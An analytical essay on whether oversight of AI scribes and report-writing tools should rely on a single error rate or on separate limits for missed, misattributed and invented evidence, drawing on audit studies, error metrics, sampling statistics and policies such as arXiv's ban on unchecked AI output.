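# Should oversight of AI depend on the type of error or on the error rate?

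## Missed, misattributed and invented evidence

Many AI systems turn a recording, a folder of documents or a set of search results into something other people rely on, such as a clinical note, a literature review or a forensic report. The output can leave out evidence that was in the input, attribute real evidence to the wrong person or source, or include invented evidence. Whoever decides how closely to supervise such a system has to choose how to assess its errors. The simplest choice is a single overall error rate. They could instead set a separate limit for each type of error, or ignore the type and grade each error by the damage it could do.

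A fictional consultation illustrates the types of error. A woman phones her doctor about a cough that has lasted two weeks. The doctor asks about allergies, and she says penicillin once gave her a rash. The doctor then asks about illness in the family, and she says her mother has diabetes. The doctor explains that it is impossible to listen to her chest over the phone and asks her to come in on Thursday if the cough has not cleared.

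Three AI scribes (programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note) write this up, and each makes one mistake. The first note leaves out the penicillin allergy. The second lists diabetes as the patient's own condition. The third includes the line "chest clear on examination".

The dropped allergy is missed evidence, which is relevant information that was available to the system but is missing from its output. Many authors call this omission. The diabetes entry is misattributed evidence, which is real information or a real source attached to the wrong claim, person, time or document. The chest examination is invented evidence, or fabrication, which is a fact, finding, quotation or source that does not exist.

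Commercial products make very similar mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three scribes. The failures they verified include a note that omitted allergy status although the clinician had asked and the patient had answered, a grandmother's cancer attributed to the patient's mother, and examination findings recorded from a telephone call.

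Some errors are hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose a patient says on the phone that her rash is red, and the note records a red rash on examination. This is misattribution, because the content is real but its source is wrong, yet Fox and colleagues count history rewritten as examination as an addition. Another of their cases is harder to classify. The clinician prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note records 500 mg up to four times a day. The drug and the patient are right, but nobody in the consultation gave that dose, so it strictly meets the definition of an invention, though most readers would probably call it a garbled copy.

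Misattribution also takes several forms. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts incorrect scientific citations into nine categories, ranging from factual errors that are fairly easy to detect to subtler distortions of meaning that a checker can find only by understanding the cited evidence.

The everyday word "hallucination" obscures these differences. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines hallucinations as plausible outputs that contain "fabricated or inaccurate information". This definition does not distinguish the invented examination from the misplaced diabetes, and it excludes the missing allergy. Yet omission is not rare. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sorted roughly 7,000 failures by 83 models into 17 categories, and "Missing Required Element" was the second most common, though it covers skipped instructions as well as missed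 evidence. They note that researchers have paid this category little attention.

### Facts, claims and links

Recall is the share of relevant facts in the source that the output covers, and precision is the share of the output's claims that the evidence supports. Missed evidence lowers recall, and invented evidence lowers precision. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses nearly the same setup to evaluate long answers.

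Scoring misattributed evidence requires splitting each fact into an item and a link, such as diabetes and the person who has it. The faulty note has the right item but the wrong link. A scorer that compares whole facts counts this one error twice. "The mother has diabetes" is in the transcript but not the note, which lowers recall, and "the patient has diabetes" is in the note but not the transcript, which lowers precision.

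Suppose the consultation contains ten relevant facts and a perfect note contains ten claims. The note without the allergy has recall of 9/10 and precision of 9/9. The note with the invented examination has recall of 10/10 and precision of 10/11. The diabetes note scores 9/10 on both.

The double penalty is sometimes fair. The doctor who reads the diabetes note misses a true family history and also sees a false diagnosis. But citing page 12 instead of page 21 is surely one error, and many scoring schemes would count it twice.

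### Three denominators

Each type of error is naturally measured against a different total. Missed evidence is a share of the facts in the sources, invented evidence is a share of the claims in the output, and misattributed evidence is a share of the links between claims and sources, which are the citations in a report with references. Missing 5% of the facts and inventing 5% of the claims therefore does not give a combined error rate of 10%.

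Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used separate denominators for different types of error in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*. They gave three language models the same evidence from an Android phone and asked each for a forensic report. Reviewers had already chosen 27 facts that a report should contain. The researchers then split each report into individual claims and checked the claims and the citations separately.

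| Model | Facts missed | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Required citations not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 of 27 | 46 of 203 | 21 of 189 |
| Qwen | 0 of 27 | 26 of 202 | 44 of 189 |
| Llama | 0 of 27 | 56 of 142 | 135 of 135 |

All three models have perfect scores on missed evidence. Gemini and Qwen have similar error totals, at 67 and 70, but Gemini made nearly twice as many bad claims as Qwen and half as many bad citations. The totals are also imprecise, because a bad claim with a bad citation can be counted twice. The citation count itself combines different types of error. Das and colleagues note that an invalid reference may point to a real record under the wrong identifier, or to evidence that is not in the accepted file. The study covers only six reports by light or ageing models, so its scoring method is more useful than its scores.

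For a second phone in the same study, the rules allowed no reportable facts, so recall would have been zero divided by zero. The models still made 48 substantive claims about it, and 39 of them were unsupported or contradicted.

*Wyvern* (2026), a framework for generating reports with references, uses "citation recall" for the share of claims that their cited references support, and "citation precision" for the share of citations that help to support a claim. These terms can mislead, because neither measures the share of facts in the sources that the report includes. A report could have perfect citation recall and still leave out most of the evidence.

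Compiling the list of source facts takes the most work, because somebody has to decide what mattered. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) therefore uses Formula 1 racing, where timing data give a complete list of the checkable facts behind each pit stop or overtaking attempt. On the Portuguese questions, the most precise model, grok-4.3, got 89% of its claims right but covered only 46% of the facts, and it ranked last when the score combined both measures. In English it ranked first among the models without special training for the task, so this is not a fixed trait of grok-4.3, but a system can still keep its precision high by writing very little.

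Few fields have anything like race telemetry. Clinician-written reference notes are the usual answer key for scoring AI scribes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 of these notes against transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. *Beyond Precision* takes its list of facts from documents retrieved for the question, so a fact the search never found cannot count as missed. An omission rate is therefore only as reliable as the list used to calculate it, and an error rate calculated per output claim does not include omissions at all.

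### Earlier three-way scores

Computer scientists were splitting errors three ways long before language models. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs read articles and filled in database templates, and scorers compared the result with a human answer key. A fill was missing if only the key had it, spurious if only the program had it, and incorrect if both had one and they disagreed. For the fifth conference, in 1993, Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, made one number official, the error per response fill:

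$$\frac{\text{incorrect} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{partial} + \text{missing} + \text{spurious}}{\text{correct} + \text{partial} + \text{incorrect} + \text{missing} + \text{spurious}}$$

They also kept a separate rate for each type of error, each with its own denominator. Missing fills were divided by the number of fills in the key, spurious fills by the number the program had produced, and incorrect fills by the number of cases where both the key and the program had a fill. They objected that precision and recall distinguish only missing fills from spurious ones, while incorrect fills count against both measures without being shown separately.

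Chinchor and Sundheim also gave an example of three imaginary programs that make different errors but all have an error rate of 73%. The first misses nothing, gets 25 fills wrong outright and adds 10 spurious ones. The second misses 20, gets 5 wrong and adds 10. The third misses 20, gets 15 wrong and adds none. They thought the single rate was a reasonable headline figure as long as the three separate rates were reported with it.

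Speech recognition has the same split under other names. Word error rate adds up deletions, substitutions and insertions and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. Since a program can insert any number of words, the rate can exceed 100%. Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, carried the idea over to extracted facts as the slot error rate:

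$$\text{SER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S, D and I are substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of items in the answer key. Their target was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With C correct items, and precision and recall weighted equally, the error it implies is

$$1 - F = \frac{S + \tfrac{1}{2}(D + I)}{C + S + \tfrac{1}{2}(D + I)}$$

so a deletion or an insertion counts for half a substitution. The three faulty notes show the effect. By slot error rate each of them scores 10%. By the F-measure the diabetes note has an error of 10% and the other two about 5% each. Nobody decided that misattribution is twice as bad as omission; the weighting came along with the formula.

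None of the older categories exactly matches a type of evidence error. "Incorrect" and "substitution" are broader than misattribution because they include the halved dose as well as the misattributed diabetes.

Makhoul and colleagues argued that errors should count equally because an error rate reflects the burden on the user, who has half as many errors to correct when the number of errors is halved. They allowed for different weights in particular applications but saw no compelling reason to use them when developing the technology. Their argument holds if the user corrects every error, but a doctor who doesn't notice that an allergy is missing won't correct the omission, and the patient bears the consequences.

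### Oversight and expected harm

Oversight is stricter when it imposes more checking, restriction or human approval on a system. A hospital might review one in twenty of the scribe's notes, or all of them. It might also require a clinician to approve each note before it enters the record, allow the scribe for routine visits but not for prescribing, or withdraw it. For forensic work, Das and colleagues recommend using language models only for drafting and leaving citation checks and final approval to the investigator.

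A simple formula connects these measures to the types of error. For each type t, let $n_t$ be the number of errors in some fixed amount of work, say a hundred notes. Let $h_t$ be their mean harm grade, which is how serious the consequences would be if nobody corrected them, and let $c_t$ be the catch rate, the share that someone finds and corrects before anyone uses the output. Then

$$\text{expected uncaught harm} = \sum_t n_t \times h_t \times (1 - c_t)$$

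Counting every type of error over the same hundred notes gives the rates a common denominator. The oversight measures then affect different parts of the calculation. Review raises the catch rate, but if reviewers see half the notes and spot 60% of the errors in them, the catch rate is only 30%. Restricting use lowers the number of errors, and also their harm grade if the forbidden tasks are the dangerous ones. Withdrawal reduces the number of errors to zero.

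If every type of error had the same harm grade and catch rate, the total number of errors would be enough to calculate the uncaught harm. When catch rates differ, two scribes with the same error rate can leave different amounts of harm. Suppose two scribes each make ten errors per hundred notes, every error has a harm grade of 2, and clinicians catch 30% of omissions and 80% of inventions. A scribe with eight omissions and two inventions leaves 12 units of uncaught harm, twice the 6 units left by a scribe with two omissions and eight inventions.

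If the harm grade of an invention rises to 7, each omission still contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and each invention now contributes 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the scribes are level again at 14 units each. The types can therefore differ greatly in harm and in catch rate while the overall error rate remains a good guide, because only the product of the two factors matters. Even when the products differ, the error rate can mislead only if the mix of errors also varies between scribes. If every scribe had the same proportions of each type, the total would rank them correctly whatever the weights.

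The formula is rough. Harm grades usually come from an ordered scale, so a grade of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a grade of 2. Multiplying the averages is also exact only if reviewers catch serious and trivial errors of the same type about equally often, and they may well catch serious ones more often.

The question is whether missed, misattributed and invented evidence differ enough in harm grade and catch rate to change a decision about release, review or withdrawal. There is some reason to suspect that catch rates do. Fox and colleagues had language models score a flawed clinical note against a clean copy. The models ranked the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but 50–63% of the time when it lacked something, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

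No study found so far tests the three-way split against aggregate accuracy as a rule for deployment. Such a study would apply both rules to the same systems and compare the harm that reached users. The closest is probably *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in six set-ups. Replacing a single-step search with a multi-step one raised mean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% but also raised the rate of high-risk errors from 9.6% to 10.3%. A rule based on high-risk errors would therefore reject the multi-step search that a rule based on accuracy would choose. The differences are small, however, and the study labelled wrong answers by how dangerous they were, not by whether the model had missed, misattributed or invented the evidence. The answer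 therefore has to come from partial tests, most of which measure only one factor of the formula.

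## The case for a single error rate

A single error rate has a better defence than Makhoul and colleagues' argument from the user's burden. Even if some types of error do far more harm than others, the total often ranks systems correctly, and sorting errors by type creates its own problems.

### When the total is enough

Let $w_t = h_t(1 - c_t)$ be the weight of type t, meaning the harm that an average error of that type does after review has caught what it can. Let N be the total number of errors and $p_t$ the share of them that belongs to type t. The formula for uncaught harm then becomes

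$$\text{expected uncaught harm} = \sum_t n_t w_t = N \sum_t p_t w_t = N\bar{w}$$

Harm is the number of errors multiplied by the average weight of an error, $\bar{w}$. If two systems have the same average weight, the one with more errors does more harm. The averages are equal when all types of error weigh the same or when the two systems have the same mix of types.

Neither condition has to hold exactly. Suppose an invention has a weight of 3 and an omission a weight of 1, and inventions make up 20% of one scribe's errors and 30% of another's. The average weights per error are then 1.4 and 1.6. Ranking the scribes by total errors gives the wrong order only if the first scribe makes up to about 14% more errors than the second.

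The average weight of a system's errors also has to lie between the weights of the mildest and the worst types. So if the worst type weighs k times as much as the mildest, a system that makes more than k times as many errors as another does more total harm, whatever the mix of types in each.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough value for k. The researchers ran eight acted consultations through seven scribes, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4 or more for 18.8% of inventions, 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 5.3% of omissions. If the share of serious errors is the weight, k is about 3.5, though these weights leave out the catch rate. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six depending on the scribe, so a simple count probably separates the best product from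 the worst, but it can't settle the order of the products in between.

A cautious regulator could give every error the weight of the worst type instead of using an average. If the total is still acceptable, the regulator does not need to know the mix of error types.

### Invented and missing authors

The best evidence for a stable mix of errors comes from a memory test. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. The models had no search tool, and all three are well behind current ones.

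The composite error rate for each answer is (H + U)/(M + H + U), where M is the number of names that match, H is the number of names in the answer that are not on the paper, and U is the number of true authors missing from the answer. This rate exceeded 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was 17% for Claude and 36% for the other two models.

The researchers then separately calculated the share of produced names that were wrong and the share of true authors that were missing. Across thirteen bands of citation count, the two rates differed by 0.7 percentage points on average and never by more than 2.2. For papers with 513 to 1,024 citations, 70.2% of the names produced were wrong and 68.0% of the true authors were missing. Each rate also correlated with the composite at about 0.94 or higher. Those correlations are high partly because the composite includes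 both rates, but the two rates do fall together across the citation bands, so reporting them separately added little to the composite.

This agreement is partly arithmetic. The models had to list names and had no way to decline. When a model gives four names for a paper with four authors, each wrong name takes the place of a real author, so H and U must be equal. When every name is wrong, as usually happened with obscure papers, both rates are 100% regardless of the list's length. But an AI scribe can leave out an allergy without putting anything in its place, so its two rates can differ.

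The mix of errors also varied within the study. For papers with one author, the models produced 2.5 names on average and 2.3 of them were wrong, so they missed about 0.8 authors per paper. Wrong names therefore made up roughly three quarters of the errors. For papers with eleven or more authors, the models produced 10.0 names on average and 7.0 were wrong, so they missed at least eight authors per paper, and wrong names made up less than half of the errors.

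A wrong name can also belong to a real researcher. Zhong and colleagues compared each answer only with the paper's own author list, so they counted crediting a real researcher with someone else's paper as a hallucination. By the definitions used here, that error is a misattribution.

The study is good evidence for using a single error rate when a system has to fill a known number of slots. It is much weaker evidence for doing so with clinical notes or research reports, where a system can leave something out without a visible gap.

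### A census of three scribes

Another argument for a single rate is that error types are hard to measure. Somebody has to label each error, and the census of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the method.

The census covers 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates. The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American clinic visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. The researchers planted traps in 30 of their scenarios, but the traps don't explain the results, because notes from the 40 scenarios had the lowest failure rates.

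Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one known kind of failure, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors, and the same model set aside more than half as unimportant. A panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, reviewed the remaining 5,898. Both had instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes.

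Several passes could find the same mistake, so the 618 include duplicates. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, checked separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. However, they judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, which suggests that the panel was stricter about what counts as an error than a practising doctor would be. The researchers build commercial evaluation tools but did not use their own products to count the errors.

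To find out how much the count depended on the panel's instructions, they had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from a sample of 115 notes again, changing only the instruction. The model now had to keep an error, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record. The share of candidates it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

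| Who reviewed the candidates | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error | Omissions as a share of confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The strict panel also confirmed some types of error more often than others. Over the whole census, it confirmed 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content and 20.7% of those for a wrong person or source, but only 6.1% of those for omission. A reviewer can settle an alleged fabrication by checking the transcript. For an alleged omission, the reviewer must also decide whether the note needed the fact, and if that is arguable, the instructions were to reject the candidate.

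Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors. If the panel had confirmed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest class.

### Other audits of scribes

In earlier audits with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) found 83% for one commercial product and 54% for another. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found 76.3% across five products. Kernberg and colleagues found 86.3% in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts. Draper and colleagues found a share in the same range, 83.8%, for the seven scribes in their study.

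These reviewers looked for errors in different ways. Biro and colleagues relied on medical residents who had played the doctor in the consultation and then read the draft note. Anderson and colleagues graded notes against a list of key elements for each case, which is a good way to find omissions, so it isn't surprising that they found many.

The audits' omission figures look more alike when they are given as a share of notes rather than a share of errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 356 of their own draft notes and reported an accidental omission in 18%. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a confirmed omission. The methods differ so much that the match may be a coincidence. Still, unlike a share of errors, a share of notes doesn't depend on how many errors of other types the reviewers found.

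### Whether totals are any more reliable

The total error rate partly reflects how people measured it, just as a defender of the single rate could conclude about the error mix. The total also varied more in the four-way comparison. The share of notes with an error ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, while the omission share ranged from 22.3% to 33.9%.

This doesn't make separate limits safe, because a limit applies to the number of errors of a type, not their share. In the same sample, confirmed omissions rose from about 27 under the strictest standard to about 290 under the most lenient. The comparison probably also understates how far the mix can shift, because all four standards were applied to the same candidates, and a different search would have produced different ones. Omissions made up 31.1% of these candidates, so a reviewer who keeps nearly everything will end up close to that figure.

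The rates changed with the instructions, and the ranking of products held only in part. One scribe had the lowest share of confirmed candidates under both instructions, but the other two swapped places, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold.

Sorting errors by type adds a source of error that a total avoids. The pass that looked for anything unusual found 196 of the confirmed errors, and these had no type. Fox and colleagues sorted them with a program that matched keywords in the descriptions. This raised the number of omissions from 78 to 143 and left 41 errors without a type, while the total stayed at 618.

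But a total can weight some types of error more than others without showing it. The panel confirmed suspected omissions at a quarter of the rate for suspected fabrications, so its total effectively gives a suspected omission a quarter as much weight as a suspected fabrication. A type of error that nobody looks for gets no weight. The census did not look for wrong drug terminology or stigmatising language, and a buyer who sees only the 31.3% cannot know that.

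The effect of the method is therefore a strong reason to compare systems using one fixed, published method, but only a weak reason to prefer a single error rate to a breakdown by type. The single rate's remaining advantage is that it doesn't depend on how errors are sorted into types.

### The rule of three

Splitting also costs data, and the cost is greatest for rare errors. Suppose a hospital checks n documents and finds no errors. If the true share of documents with an error is p, and the documents are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes the chance 5%:

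$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works for subgroups, such as an age band, where n is the subgroup's size.

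If the hospital checks about 1,000 documents and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all its documents contain one. Suppose it wants separate limits for missed, misattributed and invented evidence. Three limits of 0.3% would allow a total of up to 0.9%, so to keep the same overall protection it sets each limit at 0.1%. Each document can be checked for all three types, so the hospital needs about 3,000 error-free documents in total, rather than 3,000 for each type.

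Tracking errors by type requires more documents only when the limits are tighter. A thousand documents without errors are enough to show that the rate of each type is below 0.3%, since no type can be more frequent than all errors combined. A hospital that wants a stricter limit for inventions alone, say 0.05%, needs about 6,000 documents, however it treats the other types.

Testing several limits at once also makes it more likely that at least one type passes by luck. Suppose the hospital drops the check for a type as soon as that type passes, and all three true rates are exactly at the limit. Each type then has a 5% chance of passing. If the types are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. The hospital can bring this back to 5% by testing each type at a confidence level of 98.3%. The same algebra then gives 4.1/n instead of 3/n, so the hospital needs about 4,100 documents.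 *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* presents this freedom to choose the confidence level as an advantage over the rule of three.

A hospital that releases the scribe only if all three types pass doesn't need this correction, because a lucky pass on one type isn't enough for release. But good systems will sometimes fail. A scribe that makes an error of each type in one document out of 10,000 is well within every limit, yet it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 documents and so failing the single test. With 3,000 documents, the chance is 59%. A hospital can design a test that allows an error or two, but this requires even more documents. With one error in a sample of n documents, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n.

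"Clean" only means that the checker found nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a finding of no events means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly anyone looked. In the scribe census sample, 72% of notes were clean by the strict panel's standard and 3.5% by the lenient one. Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges were close to chance at noticing omissions, so if the checker is an LLM judge, thousands of clean documents may show very little about missed evidence.

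Today's scribes have error rates far above 0.3%, so the rule of three matters mainly for rare and dangerous errors. But ordinary audits can also have too little data. The census was large for the field, yet all 18 confirmed errors in its cluster on misassigned family history came from a single consultation. They show that this failure happens, but one consultation is not enough to estimate its rate.

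Machine checking makes larger samples affordable. Model calls for the census's 565 notes cost about $530, so 3,000 notes would cost around $2,800 at the same price. Recording takes longer, because a scribe that works from audio must process each consultation in real time. The work may also need repeating after every update, and Fox and colleagues could not get version numbers from any of the three products.

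### Moving errors between categories

Separate limits also give vendors a reason to argue about labels. If the limit for misattribution is more generous than the limit for invention, a vendor will want its errors to count as misattributions. Many cases are open to argument. For example, Fox and colleagues counted 42 errors in which history was recorded as examination findings among the census's 181 additions, but a vendor could reasonably argue that these are misattributions. Reclassifying them would not change the total number of errors.

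Omissions have a similar loophole. Some annotation schemes count a fact as omitted if it appears in the wrong section of the note, but the census panel counted such facts as present. A model reviewed a sample of 40 omission candidates that the panel had rejected and attributed 10 of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note.

A single error rate only partly protects against relabelling, because a vendor can still classify an error as "not an error". Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's research team that reclassified reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the consultation, which reduced the share of flagged content in the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. The team may well have been right about many of those inferences, but the example shows that relabelling can change the total. Under either system, somebody other than the vendor has to apply the definitions.

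### Checking that the mix is stable

The case for a single error rate is strongest where the mix of error types is stable. Checking that requires sorting the errors by type. The two products that Biro and colleagues tested are a counterexample. With the same scripts and reviewers, the products made almost the same number of errors (66 and 61, in 22 notes each), but the mix of types differed significantly (P = .002).

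| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

Biro and colleagues didn't grade severity, but the ratio from Draper and colleagues shows how severity could change the comparison. If additions and wrong outputs weigh 3.5 times as much as omissions, and misplaced text weighs the same as an omission, product A scores 83.5 and product B scores 93.5. Product B would then do more harm despite making fewer errors. If misplaced text weighs nothing, the two products score about the same. If clinicians catch far fewer omissions than additions, product A could still be more harmful. The error totals, 66 for product A and 61 for product B, don't show which of these possibilities is correct.

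A change in equipment can also shift the mix of errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that could see medicine packets as well as hear the patient in simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, with 10 omissions and 36 incorrect entries. Scribes that only listen usually show roughly the reverse pattern. The mix may also change as models get larger, so checking one version doesn't establish the mix for the next.

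When errors are common, checking the mix of error types takes little data. Biro and colleagues needed only 127 errors from 44 notes to detect the difference between their two products. When errors are rare, separate limits for each type require the most data, and there are too few errors to show whether the mix is stable. Even a thousand error-free documents, which would support a low total error rate, give no information about the mix.

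## The case for separate rules for each type

A hospital that knows only its scribe's overall error rate doesn't know what to fix. Missed, misattributed and invented evidence have different causes, so a fix that removes one type can leave the others in place. This is one argument for giving each type its own rule. Another is that invented evidence damages the records people later use for checking, which could make a single instance serious however low the rate. Research funders, a preprint server and the courts all have rules or habits that seem to single out invented evidence, although several of them actually depend on something else.

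### Different causes, different remedies

A chatbot without a search tool writes a reference the same way it writes any other text, so the author, title and journal can all be plausible even if the paper doesn't exist. Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit retrieve real papers first and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that these tools almost never invent one. The remaining errors are small mistakes in details copied from the index and citations of real papers for claims they don't support.

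Automatically looking up each cited paper nearly eliminates invented references but does little about misattribution, because somebody has to read a paper to know whether it supports the claim. Neither the lookup nor the reading catches relevant papers that the search missed.

Legal research shows a similar pattern. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evaluations in which commercial tools that retrieve real cases hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. The figures come from separate studies of older models, so they can only be compared roughly. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors that remain with retrieval as incorrect or misgrounded answers.

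Different types of error need different remedies, which is a good reason to sort errors by type when repairing a system. It is a weaker reason for separate release limits, since a hospital could apply one overall limit and still give the vendor a breakdown by type. Separate limits make more sense when one type is much easier to prevent than the others. Suppose the overall limit is five errors per hundred claims, and a research tool makes four, all invented references. The tool passes, although looking up each reference would have removed all four errors. A limit close to zero for invented references would force the vendor to add that check, but the same limit for omissions might keep every product off the market.

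The argument based on how easily errors can be checked is strongest where a complete or nearly complete index exists, as it does for papers and court decisions. A clinic has no index of what its doctors examined, so checking an entry such as "chest clear on examination" means going back to the recording of the visit.

### Damage to the record

The best-known example of an invention entering the record comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an illustration, watermarked to warn readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases of American case law, then added the full text of the fake case and turned its citations into links to other fake cases.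 The text stayed for a few days in these databases, which lawyers use to check whether a case exists.

The formula for uncaught harm doesn't include this kind of damage, because it treats errors as independent. Suppose each uncorrected error leads to r further copies on average, and each copy leads to r more. One original error then produces a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{for } r < 1$$

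Suppose each copy of an invented claim leads people to make r more copies on average. One invention then produces two errors in total if r is 0.5, and ten if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the total has no limit. A single invention can therefore matter almost regardless of the error rate, but only if r is at least close to 1.

*Varghese* did not spread like that. Within days the databases replaced its text with an image, and over the next three years only one other court cited the fake case, in a disciplinary decision about the danger of hallucinated authority. But *Varghese* is probably the most famous fake case, and the judge had labelled it as fake, so it is weak evidence about inventions that nobody has noticed. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that the documented incidents now include judges' own orders. Westlaw and Lexis place warnings on decisions that discuss suspect citations (797 on Westlaw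 and 889 on Lexis by early June 2026), but a decision that relied on an invention without anyone noticing would carry no warning.

Other types of error also spread through records. If the next doctor copies the faulty notes from the phone consultation, the new record will also wrongly show the patient with her mother's diabetes and without a penicillin allergy. In legal work, misattribution may be harder to stop than invention, because a real case cited for the wrong point passes an existence check from the start. The argument from damage to the record therefore supports strict rules for any output that other people will reuse. It supports a special rule for invention only if inventions are copied more often or corrected less often, and the history of *Varghese* doesn't show that.

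### Research misconduct

The US health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which apply to research funded by its Public Health Service, list fabrication first and define it as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". But they also cover some errors of the other two types. Falsification includes omitting data or results so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism, a form of misattribution, means using another person's ideas, results or words without proper credit.

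Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism all have to pass the same test to count as misconduct. The act must depart significantly from accepted practice, the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must make misconduct more likely than not. Honest error doesn't count as misconduct, though the researcher has to prove that the error was honest. A six-year time limit applies to all three, except when the researcher goes on using or citing the fabricated, falsified or plagiarized material.

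The rules therefore name the type of error but depend mainly on the researcher's state of mind. That test is hard to apply to an AI scribe, which has none of the intentions the rules describe when it omits an allergy, but it is easier to apply to the person using the scribe. HHS defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and a researcher who publishes a model's output without reading it could plausibly meet that definition. An omission could count too, if it distorted the reported results.

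### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained that if there is incontrovertible evidence that authors did not check what a model generated, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

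CERN Courier (2026) describes the ban as enforcement of existing policy. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. A banned author can ask for reinstatement after the year, but may at first be limited to submitting peer-reviewed work, typically until three such papers have been accepted.

Dietterich's examples of incontrovertible evidence, which 404 Media lists, include hallucinated references and comments that the model left in the text, such as an offer to make changes to a 200-word summary. Both matter to arXiv because they show that no author read the text properly, even though the offer isn't missed, misattributed or invented evidence.

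Some made-up numbers show why an invented reference is such useful proof. Suppose the authors of 10% of papers never checked the AI output in them, and errors occur at these rates:

| Error found | Unchecked papers containing it | Checked papers containing it | Chance that nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 30% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Misattributed claim | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Missed relevant paper | 80% | 60% | 13% |

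The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For invented references, it is 0.1 × 0.3 divided by the sum of 0.1 × 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.001. Unchecked papers contain more errors of every type, but careful authors also misread some papers and miss others, so those errors are weak evidence that nobody checked. An invented reference is strong evidence, so the ban can be justified even if the reference does no harm.

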